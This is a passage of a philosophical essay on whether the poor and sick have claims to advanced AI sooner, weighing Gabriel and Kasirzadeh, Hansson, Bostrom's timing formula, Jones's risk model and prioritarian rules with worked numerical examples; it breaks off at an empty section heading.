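Nozick thinks his researcher can keep the drug because other people have no claim on it. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technologies, including people who did not directly help to make them. On their account, a person must get goods or services she can use, not just a theoretical opportunity, whether directly, through a government or other intermediary, or as a share of the money. Iason Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, so the claim would apply to his own employer.

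Gabriel and Kasirzadeh open with the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and hid them for more than a century to protect their business. The Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn independently invented a similar instrument and demonstrated it in public in 1723, and within a decade forceps were part of standard medical practice. The Chamberlens withheld a finished tool, whereas the grievance of the woman who dies in 2038 is that the tool came too late. An argument for sharing forceps may not show that anyone should have invented them sooner. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer five arguments, which differ in whether they also support inventing tools sooner.

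Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also argue from human rights. People have rights to health, food and schooling, so they have a claim to a technology when it is the only way, or the best feasible way, to secure them. Critics can object that these rights bind states and not technology companies. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that when states fail, the duty extends to whoever is most able to help. They accept that the claim ends once people's basic rights are met, and that AI may not yet be necessary for most of those rights. In the fever region, though, the system exists and people are dying without its help, so the argument supports getting that help to them sooner. The argument gives less support to the woman with the incurable disease, because what people can demand as a basic right depends partly on the technology of their era, and hers has no cure. An international covenant of 1966 does require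 states to take steps to develop science, but that duty includes no deadline for results.

The argument from beneficence gives the most direct support for speed. It holds that anyone who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it, and each year without a cure brings deaths that someone might have prevented. One objection is that advanced AI costs a fortune to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that even a large sum is small relative to the benefit to the world. That answers the objection about money, but it doesn't address the danger of moving faster. If hurrying by a year raised the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, it would cause about 80 million deaths in expectation among people now alive. That is more than die in a year from all causes, so even an AI that prevented every death for a year would not make up for the added risk. If the added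 risk were much smaller, the argument would favour haste.

The third argument is that it is unfair for people to be worse off through no fault of their own, as when a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before her fifth birthday than one born in a high-income country. Many philosophers agree that this is unfair but deny that unfairness alone obliges anyone to act, and others ask why the remedy should be technology when money would do. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh hold that unfairness does give people weighty reasons to act, and that because the transfers of money are not happening, the duty increasingly falls on those who control an effective alternative. But this argument is about gaps between people, and a delay does not always widen them. If a cure comes three years late for everyone, the gap between a patient in Chad and a patient in Japan need not grow, and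 if the Japanese patient would have had the cure first, the delay keeps the gap smaller for a while. The argument therefore supports sharing a cure fairly once it exists, but it supports an earlier cure only if the poor would be among the first to get it.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's "global tree of knowledge" argument also supports only a claim to a share of what AI produces. They argue that AI developers owe something back because they draw on centuries of mathematics and science, and on the present work of teachers, miners and taxpayers. Nozick denied that people owe anything for public goods that simply come their way. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies actively use this knowledge on an industrial scale to make money. Another objection is that a remote islander or a small child may have contributed nothing. They answer that no one can trace each person's contribution, so the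 best practical course is to ensure that everyone benefits. But this kind of debt arises when somebody makes something from what others have contributed, so contributors can't yet claim a return on a cure that doesn't exist.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also accept that developers may need to limit what they share when a technology could do great harm as well as good. They suggest that developers in such cases deliver the benefit in a safer form, such as a tool or service. For example, the rural clinic that never applied for the powerful biology model could get test results from a laboratory that has it.

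Their last argument is that the world economy is itself unjust. Its rules are coercive, people cannot opt out of them, and they favour rich countries, while hunger affects 650 million people. Those who gain from the system share a duty to put it right. Governments write the trade rules, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that technology companies must act if governments don't, because the companies profit from the same system and have unusual power to change its results. Patten's point about neglect at home limits how much poverty one can blame on the rules, though the argument doesn't require the rules to explain all of it. People who suffer an injustice now can demand a prompt remedy, but not any particular future AI, because fairer trade or money could begin to remedy it this year.

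Of the five, only beneficence gives the woman of 2038 much of a claim to have been cured sooner, and only if the danger to others was small. People who lack a technology that already exists have a far broader case.

### The complaint against release

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention, but don't develop, another reason people might have a claim on advanced technology. Building it often exposes people far away to risk, and its makers may owe them something for that. The same risk also gives those people grounds for the opposite complaint, against releasing dangerous AI, which is stronger if most of the gains go to others.

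The reverse complaint depends less on the choice of baseline than the original one does. A farmer who dies in a catastrophe loses a life she already had, so she is worse off than she was before, than she would have been without the release, and, on almost any view, than she was entitled to be. If no catastrophe comes, she may have lost nothing, and her complaint is only that someone risked her life.

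Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The comparison fits a dying patient who could expect to receive the resulting treatments. It fits the farmer badly if she is healthy and the treatments would never reach her district, because she would then bear the risk for other people's benefit.

She can't simply demand that nobody ever put her at risk. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has tried to work out when such a demand can be overridden. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), he begins by rejecting the standard method of adding up everyone's expected gains and losses. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Sending the repairman causes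 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas causes ten, so the standard method favours sending him. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to expose one man to so much of the risk.

He proposes instead that each person has a right not to be exposed to risk "through the actions of others", which other considerations can sometimes override. He tries several rules for when they can. If a benefit to anyone could justify the risk, the farmer would have no protection. If only a benefit to herself could justify it, she could veto a stranger's driving, and nearly all technology would have to stop. But drivers can exchange risks, since each gains from being allowed to drive. The exchange can also be indirect, as when I live near a factory that makes something you use and you live near one that makes something I use. So Hansson considers allowing any risk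 that is part of a social system that works to the exposed person's advantage.

That is still too permissive. In a society of two classes, one class might live safely while the other does all the dangerous work and ends up only slightly better off than it would be outside society. This system works to everyone's advantage, but it treats the workers unfairly. Hansson therefore adds that the system must be equitable, which includes giving the person exposed to the risk a fair share of its advantages. He calls the result a preliminary proposal.

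Critics of any right against risk say it would forbid ordinary life. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* considers two ways to avoid this, ignoring risks below some threshold or allowing risks in return for compensation, and finds serious practical problems with both. Hansson avoids a threshold by asking whether the whole system of risks and benefits is equitable, but "equitable" is so vague that two people who accept his test could disagree about almost any real policy.

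### Applying the test to release and to restraint

Suppose a company's release of a new AI carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, and the farmer would otherwise live another forty years. She loses 0.04 years of expected life, or about fifteen days. If the AI also gives her a 1-in-200 chance of escaping an illness that would have taken twenty years off her life, she gains about 36 days, which is more than she loses. If she gets no medical or other benefit from the AI, she is fifteen days worse off, and the release fails the test.

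The release may be inequitable even if she benefits overall. If she gains three weeks on balance while people in rich countries gain five years, she is in much the same position as the workers in Hansson's two-class society. She also cannot impose a comparable risk on the company's owners, as one driver can on another. Sharing the benefits more widely could change both results, but it would have to begin before the release, since a catastrophe would leave nobody to compensate.

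The test may not apply to restraint at all. Nobody caused the fever, and the medical AI's makers limited only their own system, so they can say they exposed nobody to anything. A ministry that forbids other people's systems can't say this as easily, because its own action lowers a patient's chance of rescue.

If restraint does count as a burden, the fever region has a strong case. For each resident, the board's review added 200 times as much risk of death as it removed. If the review had taken one week instead of four, the ratio would still have been 50 to 1. The patients' position resembles the repairman's, since they face a large danger so that billions of other people can avoid a tiny one.

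But Hansson's test applies to a whole system, which can benefit someone overall even if one of its rules disadvantages them. Across the region's three million people, the protection against catastrophe saves three lives in expectation, while the review leads to 600 deaths. If the same system also paid for health care that saved more than 597 other people, the residents would gain from it on balance. They would still need a fair share of its advantages, and the sick may have a special claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on risk, which draws on Hansson's later work, adds that an equitable system can be required to remove or compensate for social inequalities caused by disease and disability. On that reading, health care for the region's healthy majority would not be enough if the fever patients got nothing.

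## Why the worse off may want AI sooner

The fever patients have more to gain than most people from an AI that acts at once, and less to lose in a catastrophe that might come years later. Bostrom generalizes this point in his paper on the timing of superintelligence. He asks how much risk of catastrophe a person should accept for the sake of her own remaining life, and how long she should want developers to delay the technology to make it safer. He concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable. If he is right, a delay that suits the average person is too long for the worst off.

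### What a patient would risk for a longer life

Bostrom compares everyone alive to a patient with advanced heart disease, because he thinks that without some great advance in medicine we will all die within decades. If the patient does nothing, she will probably live for several more months, with a small but growing daily risk of a fatal heart attack. A bypass operation might kill her, but if it succeeds she gains many years. Her choice depends on how dangerous the operation is, how much longer and better she would live after it, and whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available.

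Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. He supposes that after a successful launch everyone's chance of dying would stay at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives roughly 1,400 more years of life. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, each person's remaining life expectancy is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years whenever x is below about 97%.

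The 97% threshold depends on the assumption that people would live 1,400 years. When a reader objected that 1,400 looked arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. His paper also covers a more modest case, in which people live 60 more years instead of 40, and the threshold drops to 33%.

Another reader asked why anyone should expect the treatments to reach everybody, and suggested that perhaps only 3,000 billionaires would get them. The average person's remaining life would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the threshold would fall to around 1 in 80,000. Even that would be too high for almost everyone, since they would gain nothing. Bostrom sets aside who would get the benefits, except where that depends on timing.

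Suppose the treatments reach only two in five people in a poor country. If treated people live another 1,400 years, someone there can expect 584 years on average after a safe launch, and she should accept any risk below 93%. But if the treatments add only 20 years, she can expect 48 years on average and should accept only risks below 17%, half the limit for a person who is sure of being treated. So poor people have a much stronger reason to accept danger when the gain in lifespan is enormous than when it is modest and unreliable.

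For many of the worse off, though, the main gain might be a better life rather than a longer one. Bostrom allows for this by weighting each year by its quality. If people gain only 20 years but life becomes twice as good, the threshold for acceptable risk rises from 33% to 67%, and to 93% if life becomes ten times as good. Someone who is miserable now could therefore reasonably accept a risk that a contented person of the same age would refuse.

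### How long to wait

Developers can also launch later, after more work on safety. Each year of waiting lowers the chance that the launch kills everyone, but some people die during that year who would have lived to see a launch. Bostrom balances the two with a formula for the best delay:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

- t* is the delay, in years, that gives a person the longest life expectancy.
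- p₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work lowers that probability. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.
- m₀ is the person's yearly risk of death before the launch, which Bostrom assumes is constant. For someone with 40 expected years left, it is 1/40.
- m₁ is her yearly risk of death after a successful launch, which is 1/1400 if she can then expect 1,400 years.
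- ln is the natural logarithm. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

Suppose a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and the risk falls by 10% a year. The formula's answer then depends heavily on how much time a person has left.

| Expected years left | Best delay | Risk when the launch comes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12.7 years | 13% |
| 40 | 9.4 years | 19% |
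| 5 | None | 50% |

The patient with five years left has a sound reason to want AI launched now. If developers wait one year, the risk from the launch falls from 50% to 45%, but she has an 18% chance of dying before it happens, so her chance of being alive afterwards drops from 50% to 45%. For the person with 60 years left, the same wait raises that chance from 50% to 54%. With these numbers, anyone with less than about nine years left should want no delay. If developers wait the 9.4 years that suit the average person, the patient has only a 15% chance of living to see the launch.

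The speed of safety work matters as much as the starting risk. At a starting risk of 50%, Bostrom's average person should want an immediate launch if the risk falls by only 1% a year, because waiting would reduce it so little. She should wait 9.4 years if it falls by 10% a year, and 3.9 years if it halves every year. Fast progress also narrows the gap between the delays that the sick and the healthy should want. If the risk halves every year, even the patient with five years left should want a delay of about 14 months, and the person with 60 years left should want about four and a half years.

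Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after developers have built a system powerful enough to launch, when they can test that system and use it to help with the research. He therefore favours moving quickly until that point and then pausing, often for some months or a few years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It would suit the sick much better than a slow approach followed by a quick release, because the waiting would come when each month improves safety the most.

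A pause of this kind might not stay short. Bostrom points out that if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each new group of them will have reason to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he worries more about a single dominant company or an international body with wide discretion. A rule that ends a pause once the system passes agreed tests would give patients some protection against repeated delays.

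Other medical advances could make waiting less harmful. Bostrom says that if people became confident that ordinary research would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, since most people could expect to live that long. One reader complained that he never estimates how likely such an advance is, even though it would greatly change his results.

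The calculations so far give a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. Many economists instead apply a discount rate, which gives later years less weight. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 years of life today, and 40 are worth about 18. The average person's threshold for an immediate launch then falls from 97% to 44%. It falls to 34% for someone with 60 years left, but only to 87% for the patient with five. So the claim that most people should accept enormous risks depends heavily on how much they value life centuries from now. Discounting doesn't change the conclusion that the sick should accept more risk than the healthy.

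### Adding priority for the worse off

Each of these results concerns one person's interests, but a government has to choose a single date for everybody. Bostrom argues that prioritarianism favours an earlier date, partly because the worse off have less to lose and more to gain, and because the sick and the old are less able to wait for better odds.

Suppose nine people in ten have 60 years left, one in ten is a patient with five, and everyone could expect 1,400 years after a successful launch. With the same 50% risk falling by 10% a year, a delay of 11.6 years gives the group the most years of life in total. If each year gained by a patient counts three times as much, the best delay falls to 8.0 years, though the patients would still prefer no delay.

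Giving priority to the worse off supports an earlier launch only if they want AI sooner than others do. By the earlier rough estimates, the typical African has about 45 years left and the typical European 37, although Bostrom believes that poor people have fewer. With those figures, the formula gives a best delay of 10.3 years for the African and 8.8 for the European. The difference is small, but it doesn't support an earlier launch.

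Unequal access can reverse the result even for a poor person with less time left. Suppose a woman has 40 years to live and a successful launch would give her only 20 more. Her best delay is 19.5 years, longer than the 12.7 years that would be best for someone who has 60 years left and would gain the full benefit. She has less reason to risk a launch because she would gain less from it. Giving her interests extra weight would therefore postpone the launch.

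But if the launch also made her life twice as good, her best delay would fall to 12.9 years, and if it made her life ten times as good, to just under ten years. Bostrom's case for speed for the healthy poor therefore depends mainly on how much their lives would improve, which in turn depends on whether anyone would share the gains with them. His case is stronger for the gravely ill, who have so little time left, but they too would need access to the treatment.

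### Measuring who is worse off by age

Length of life might itself make a person better or worse off. Bostrom considers four ways of measuring this, some of which make the best delay longer and others shorter.

| What makes someone worse off | Who gets more weight | Effect on the best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer years remaining | The old and the gravely ill | Shorter |
| Fewer years already lived | The young | Longer |
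| Fewer years in total | In rich countries, mainly older people | Shorter in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Dying before about 70, the "full cup" | The young | Much longer |

Bostrom argues against counting only the years people have already had. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic disease. Both will die at 30, but a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the medicine just for having lived fewer years so far. This seems right, since both would otherwise live to 30 and would gain the same 20 years.

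Measuring by years remaining has a similar weakness. If a 20-year-old will die at 30 and a 60-year-old at 70, each has ten years left, so they count as equally badly off. Most people would think the younger one much less fortunate. Measuring by total years avoids this problem in both examples, because the comparison is 30 years with 30 in the first and 30 with 70 in the second.

Judging who is worse off by total years of life favours speed in rich countries, according to Bostrom, because the young can expect decades of medical progress and so will probably live longer than people who are now old. He thinks people around 80 have the shortest expected total lives, since anyone who has reached 100 has already outlived most people. In poor countries, newborns have short expected lives because so many die in infancy, but those who survive to early adulthood have much better prospects. Bostrom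 says it isn't obvious how these differences add up, so the measure that does best in the two examples gives no clear answer for the countries where most of the world's poor live.

The full-cup view holds that it is bad to die before about 70, but that living much longer adds little. In its strictest form, the view gives no value to years after 70. A healthy 30-year-old who expects to reach 70 then has 40 years to lose and no valuable years to gain, so she should accept no risk of death from AI unless it would improve her life in other ways. A 75-year-old has nothing to lose or gain. A 30-year-old whose illness will kill her at 50 has 20 years left and could gain 20 more, so she should accept any risk below 50%. Even on this view, some sick people have a reason to want AI sooner, though most young people have reason to be cautious.

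Bostrom rejects the full cup because he thinks it confuses age with the things that now come with age, such as pain, loneliness and failing health. He asks why a year should lose its value because it comes after the seventieth birthday if medicine restored people's youth. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who would decide for them underestimated this reluctance to give up time.

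The study is good evidence that old people value their lives. It fits less well with the other half of Bostrom's case, that people in poor health should risk a lot for a better life. A patient who would give up at most one month in twelve for excellent health values a year in her present state at no less than eleven-twelfths of a healthy year. By that measure, excellent health would make her life at most about 9% better, whereas in Bostrom's examples life becomes twice as good.

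His argument also does not refute the related "fair innings" view, which holds that people who would otherwise die before reaching a normal lifespan have a special claim to help because others have had more life than they have. Its defenders can agree that an eighty-first year might be wonderful and still give priority to someone who will die at 20. A catastrophe would also kill billions of people before they reached a normal lifespan.

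### Money and the willingness to gamble

Poor people might also accept danger in exchange for higher incomes. Jones (2023) studies this tradeoff in *The A.I. Dilemma* using a standard economic model. In the model, as people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their well-being and staying alive becomes more valuable.

How long to run a risky AI depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Jones first imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but also brings a 1% chance of extinction each year, a figure he made up for illustration. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, at a rate many economists consider realistic, the best choice is to stop after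 four and a half years, with a 57% rise in consumption and a 4% risk of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year, the best choice in both cases is never to start.

In the version in which extra consumption loses value faster, well-being equals 7 − 1/c, where c is a person's consumption as a multiple of the American average, about $40,000 a year. Being dead counts as zero. Jones sets the scale using estimates that Americans value a year of life at around $250,000, about six times what they consume in a year. An average American has a well-being of 6. Doubling her consumption would raise it only to 6.5, and no amount of consumption could raise it above 7. Americans should therefore accept at most a 7.1% chance of extinction, even for infinite consumption. The limit would be twice as high if ordinary economic growth weren't already going to provide part of the gain.

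People should accept a much higher risk if the AI also extends their lives. Jones compares ordinary growth of 2% a year with growth of 10%, and assumes that adopting the AI brings a single risk of extinction at the start. With the same measure of well-being, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for the faster growth. If the AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the limit rises to 29.0%. When the value of extra consumption falls even faster as people get richer, the limits are 1.9% for faster growth alone and 26.5% with longer lives as well. Extra years of life can make up for a risk of death much better than extra spending can, because their value doesn't shrink in the same way as people get richer.

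Jones says that people in the poorest countries, and poor people in the United States, would be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards. He doesn't give separate limits for them, but his formula can be used to calculate limits for other levels of consumption.

| Yearly consumption | Highest acceptable risk for faster growth | If AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
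| $80,000 | 2.4% | 27.0% |
| $40,000 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| $20,000 | 10.0% | 33.2% |
| $10,000 | 21.1% | 42.1% |

If AI brings only wealth, a person on $10,000 should accept almost nine times as much risk as a person on $80,000. If it also halves the death rate, the poorer person should accept only about one and a half times as much. Rich and poor people therefore have much more reason to disagree about an AI that would only make them richer than about one that would also make them less likely to die.

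These figures assume that growth reaches everyone at the same rate. If the consumption of the person on $10,000 grew by only 4% a year, her limit for growth alone would fall from 21% to 12%. If AI didn't raise her income at all, that limit would fall to zero.

The table stops at $10,000 because below about $5,700 a year, the formula gives a negative value for being alive, which implies that death would be an improvement. Someone living on $3 a day consumes about $1,100 a year, but there is no good reason to think her life isn't worth living. Very poor people would plausibly accept more danger for a large rise in income, but we can't use this model to estimate how much more.

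### People and wishes outside the calculation

Bostrom notes that one can read the risk in his model as the share of humanity that superintelligence is expected to kill. A reader pointed out that, in the simple model, a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each is exactly as good as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. He thought almost anyone would find the first launch horrifying, and charged that the paper mainly serves people who would kill most of humanity to extend a few lives. He added that the second launch is worse, because the first at least leaves survivors who can have children.

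Bostrom replied that the 97% figure only shows when life expectancy would rise, and that calling such a risk acceptable would be misleading. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that some people object to unequal results even when everyone had the same chance. The reader answered that the more detailed models have the same problem. For example, if a 50% risk falls by 5% a year, the timing formula still puts the launch at the point where the risk is 32%.

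Bostrom's reply describes his own claim fairly, but it limits what others can conclude from that claim. If a longer life expectancy isn't enough to justify a launch, a patient can't show that a delay is wrong just by showing that it shortens her life expectancy. Jones acknowledges a similar gap in his own model, which treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He says many people think extinction is worse, and that counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risks in his results.

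People want things besides a long and pleasant life. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Haggstrom makes a similar criticism in *Full speed ahead!* and adds that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He suspects that most people would think the question mad if asked whether they would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for a life of 1,000 years.

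Bostrom answers that he treats the paper's standpoint as only one part of a more complicated view. He says concern for one's children is a reason to wait and concern for one's parents is a reason to hurry, so the two may roughly cancel out. That would require people to care about their parents as much as their children, but parents often seem willing to give up more for their children than their children would for them. A dying grandmother may well prefer a delay even though she won't survive it.

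A person-affecting view also leaves out everyone who might be born later. One commenter argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality and probably driven humanity extinct long ago. Bostrom replied that governments in practice come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. But a government can give future people less weight than present citizens and still care about them a great deal. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* argues that policy should focus on short-term effects because only those are reasonably predictable. That is a good reason to distrust most forecasts about distant centuries, but we can be sure that extinction would leave no later generations.

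In Jones's model, giving more weight to future people can justify either more caution or more risk. If AI brings infinite consumption, the extra weight lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because all later generations live longer too. This result assumes that the only choice is between using AI now and never using it. If people could have the same AI ten years later at a lower risk, most of those future generations would lose nothing by the delay.

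Another reader reran Bostrom's timing model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to protect future generations. With a 20% extinction risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years, and average life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. By the same formula, the longer delay cuts the risk from about 19% to 6%.

People with the least time left lose the most from waiting, which the average doesn't show. For someone with 60 years left, waiting 11 years instead of eight months lowers life expectancy by only about 2%, because she will probably still be alive and the launch will be much safer. For the patient with five years left, it lowers life expectancy by 85%, from about 1,000 years to 150.

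## Priority to the worst off when the outcome is uncertain

Bostrom argues that priority for the worse off favours an earlier launch, and he gives extra weight to what they can expect to gain. One could instead give extra weight to whoever ends up badly off once the outcome is known. If an AI might either succeed or kill everyone, the two approaches can lead to opposite advice.

### Two groups and one gamble

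Suppose half of a population is poor and sick and the other half is well off, and a government must decide whether to release a powerful AI. The numbers below are invented and measure lifetime well-being, which is everything good in a person's life minus everything bad.

| | Restraint | Release, and AI succeeds | Release, and catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor and sick | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| Well-off | 70 | 80 | 30 |

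The catastrophe kills everyone, but nobody's lifetime total drops to zero, because people have already lived part of their lives. Two simplifying assumptions are that restraint carries no risk of catastrophe and that the government can't wait for a safer version of the AI.

Let p be the probability that release ends in catastrophe. A poor person can expect 70 − 60p from release, which is more than the 20 they get from restraint as long as p is below 83%. A well-off person can expect 80 − 50p, which is more than the 70 they get from restraint only if p is below 20%. The combined total is 150 − 110p for release and 90 for restraint, so release does more good overall up to a risk of 55%. Between 20% and 83%, release is better for the poor person and restraint is better for the well-off person.

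Prioritarians must also decide when to apply the extra weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) sets out the main options. Ex ante prioritarianism applies a function such as the square root to each person's expected well-being, then adds up the results. Ex post prioritarianism applies the function to each person's well-being in each possible outcome, adds up the results within each outcome, and then averages over the outcomes.

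With square roots, restraint scores √20 + √70, or about 12.84, on both versions. At a 60% risk, release gives the poor an expected 34 and the well-off an expected 50. The simple sum is 84, compared with 90 under restraint, so it favours restraint. But √34 + √50 is about 12.90, so ex ante priority favours release.

At a 53% risk, the simple sum narrowly favours release, by 91.7 to 90, but ex post priority does not. A success scores √70 + √80, or 17.31, and a catastrophe scores √10 + √30, or 8.64. Their probability-weighted average is 12.72, which is less than the 12.84 scored without release. The highest acceptable risk is about 61% under ex ante priority, 55% under the simple sum and 52% under ex post priority.

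Ex ante priority raises the limit because the poor, who have the worse prospects, are the ones with an interest in taking the gamble. Ex post priority gives the most weight to changes at the lowest levels of well-being, whichever group they affect. In the example, the lowest levels all result from the catastrophe or from restraint, and the well-off fall from 70 to 30 if the AI fails. If it succeeds, most of the poor's gain comes when they are already well above 20, where each further unit counts for less.

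### Maximin

Maximin, a rule John Rawls made famous, selects the option whose worst result is least bad. If a "result" is a group's prospects, the poor have the worse prospects under both policies, so the rule selects whichever policy gives them better prospects and allows release at any risk below 83%. If a "result" is what somebody might actually end up with, the worst is 10 with release and 20 without it, so the rule forbids release even at a risk of one in a trillion.

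A rule that ignores probability in this way can also be reckless. Suppose one child would die of fever under restraint with a lifetime total of 9, while everybody would get at least 10 after release, even in a catastrophe. The worst result then comes from restraint, so maximin over outcomes requires release even at a 99% risk of catastrophe.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar objection to leximin, a refinement of maximin that breaks ties by comparing the next worst off. In its example, a large group of people has a serious chronic illness, and one man has the same illness and occasional headaches. A pill could either cure everyone else or stop his headaches from getting slightly worse. Leximin favours treating his headaches, however many people the pill would otherwise cure.

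But even absolute priority for the worst off doesn't by itself lead to a ban on release. The ban comes from considering only the worst outcome. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) describes a version of leximin that finds the well-being of the worst-off person in each outcome and averages those levels, weighted by probability. In the two-group example, it averages 70 and 10, and so allows release at a risk of up to 83%.

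### When AI barely reaches the poor

Now suppose a success would raise the poor only from 20 to 25, perhaps because clinics can't afford the treatments, and everything else stays the same.

| Rule | Highest acceptable risk if success gives the poor 70 | If it gives them 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor group's own interest | 83% | 33% |
| Well-off group's own interest | 20% | 20% |
| Simple sum | 55% | 23% |
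| Ex ante priority | 61% | 25% |
| Ex post priority | 52% | 21% |
| Maximin over prospects | 83% | 33% |
| Maximin over outcomes | None | None |

Access matters more here than the choice between ex ante and ex post priority. That choice changes the limit by nine percentage points in the first case and four in the second, while poor access lowers the limit by more than thirty under either version. A government could defend a 50% risk on behalf of the poor under either version, but only if the benefits would reach them.

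The poor still have an interest in taking more risk than the well-off, although they would now gain only half as much from a success, because a poor person would lose only 10 units in a catastrophe while a well-off person would lose 40. At a 30% risk, however, release gives a poor person an expected gain of only half a unit, which makes it hard to present release as a policy for the poor.

If success raised the poor to less than 22.5, their limit would be lower than the well-off's limit of 20%. Ex ante priority would then require more caution than the simple sum does.

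### What death does to a lifetime total

Inequality measured over whole lives would remain even if a catastrophe killed rich and poor alike. The poor will have had 10 and the well-off 30, so the poor will still have had worse lives, and nobody will be left to compensate them. Both groups lose, and the gap narrows from 50 to 20 only because the well-off lose more.

The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose 1991 lecture made prioritarianism prominent, used cases of this kind against people who think inequality is bad in itself. They seem committed to saying that a disaster is in one way an improvement if it brings the better off down to everyone else's level. Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection. Prioritarians avoid it because they care about how well each life goes in absolute terms. Parfit compared the worse off to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe whether or not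 anyone lives lower down.

An early death can also put a well-off child among the worst off. Suppose half of each group is young, and a catastrophe leaves poor people with 4 if they are young and 16 if they are old, and well-off people with 10 if they are young and 50 if they are old. The group averages are still 10 and 30, so the highest acceptable risk under the simple sum stays at 55%. Under ex post priority it falls from 52% to 49%, because more people end up with very little. Under ex ante priority it falls only from 61% to 60%.

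However, children also die early under restraint. Suppose half of the poor group die young with a total of 4 and the rest reach 36, so the average is still 20. If the catastrophe again leaves every poor person with 10 and every well-off person with 30, the limit under ex post priority rises to 57%, above the limit under the simple sum. If the catastrophe's effects are also as unequal by age as before, the limit is 54%. Whether ex post priority favours caution therefore depends partly on how many early deaths restraint would fail to prevent.

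### The case for judging prospects

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond published an example that still gives the best reason to care about people's chances. As Fleurbaey presents it, a prize worth 4 can either be given to Ann or be awarded to Ann or Bob by a coin toss, and the loser gets nothing. Either way, one person ends up with 4 and the other with 0, so a rule based only on final well-being ranks the two options equally. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. Ex ante priority also ranks the coin toss higher, since √2 + √2 is more than √4 + √0.

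Critics reply that ex ante thinking implies we should keep tossing the coin forever. Once the coin lands in Ann's favour, Bob no longer has a chance, and a second toss would make their prospects equal again. Defenders can answer that fairness requires equal chances at one suitable time, and that Bob has already had his equal chance.

The poor and the well-off would succeed or perish together if the AI were released, so release is not a lottery between them, and Diamond's example supports it only indirectly. Under restraint a poor person is certain to get 20, while release at least gives her a chance at 70. At a 60% risk, release also narrows the gap between the two groups' expected well-being from 50 to 16.

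A second defence appeals to each person's own interests. If one policy gives everybody better prospects than another, it seems perverse to choose the other for their sake. Philosophers and economists call this principle ex ante Pareto, and ex post priority can violate it. Suppose everyone is in the poor group and the risk of catastrophe is 80%. Release gives each person an expected 22, compared with 20 under the ban, and everyone will share the same fate, so the gamble creates no inequality. Yet ex post priority forbids release, because it allows a risk of at most 75% for this population. The ban therefore leaves every patient with worse prospects.

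One answer is that expected well-being may be a poor guide to a person's own interests. The 83% figure is based on the assumption that she should give a possible loss of ten units the same weight as an equally likely gain of ten. If a prudent person would instead give the loss more weight, and the square root correctly described her caution, her own limit would also be 75% and the conflict would disappear. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ex post prioritarianism still violates ex ante Pareto if people's caution about their own lives follows a different curve from the priority given to the worse off.

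### The case for judging outcomes

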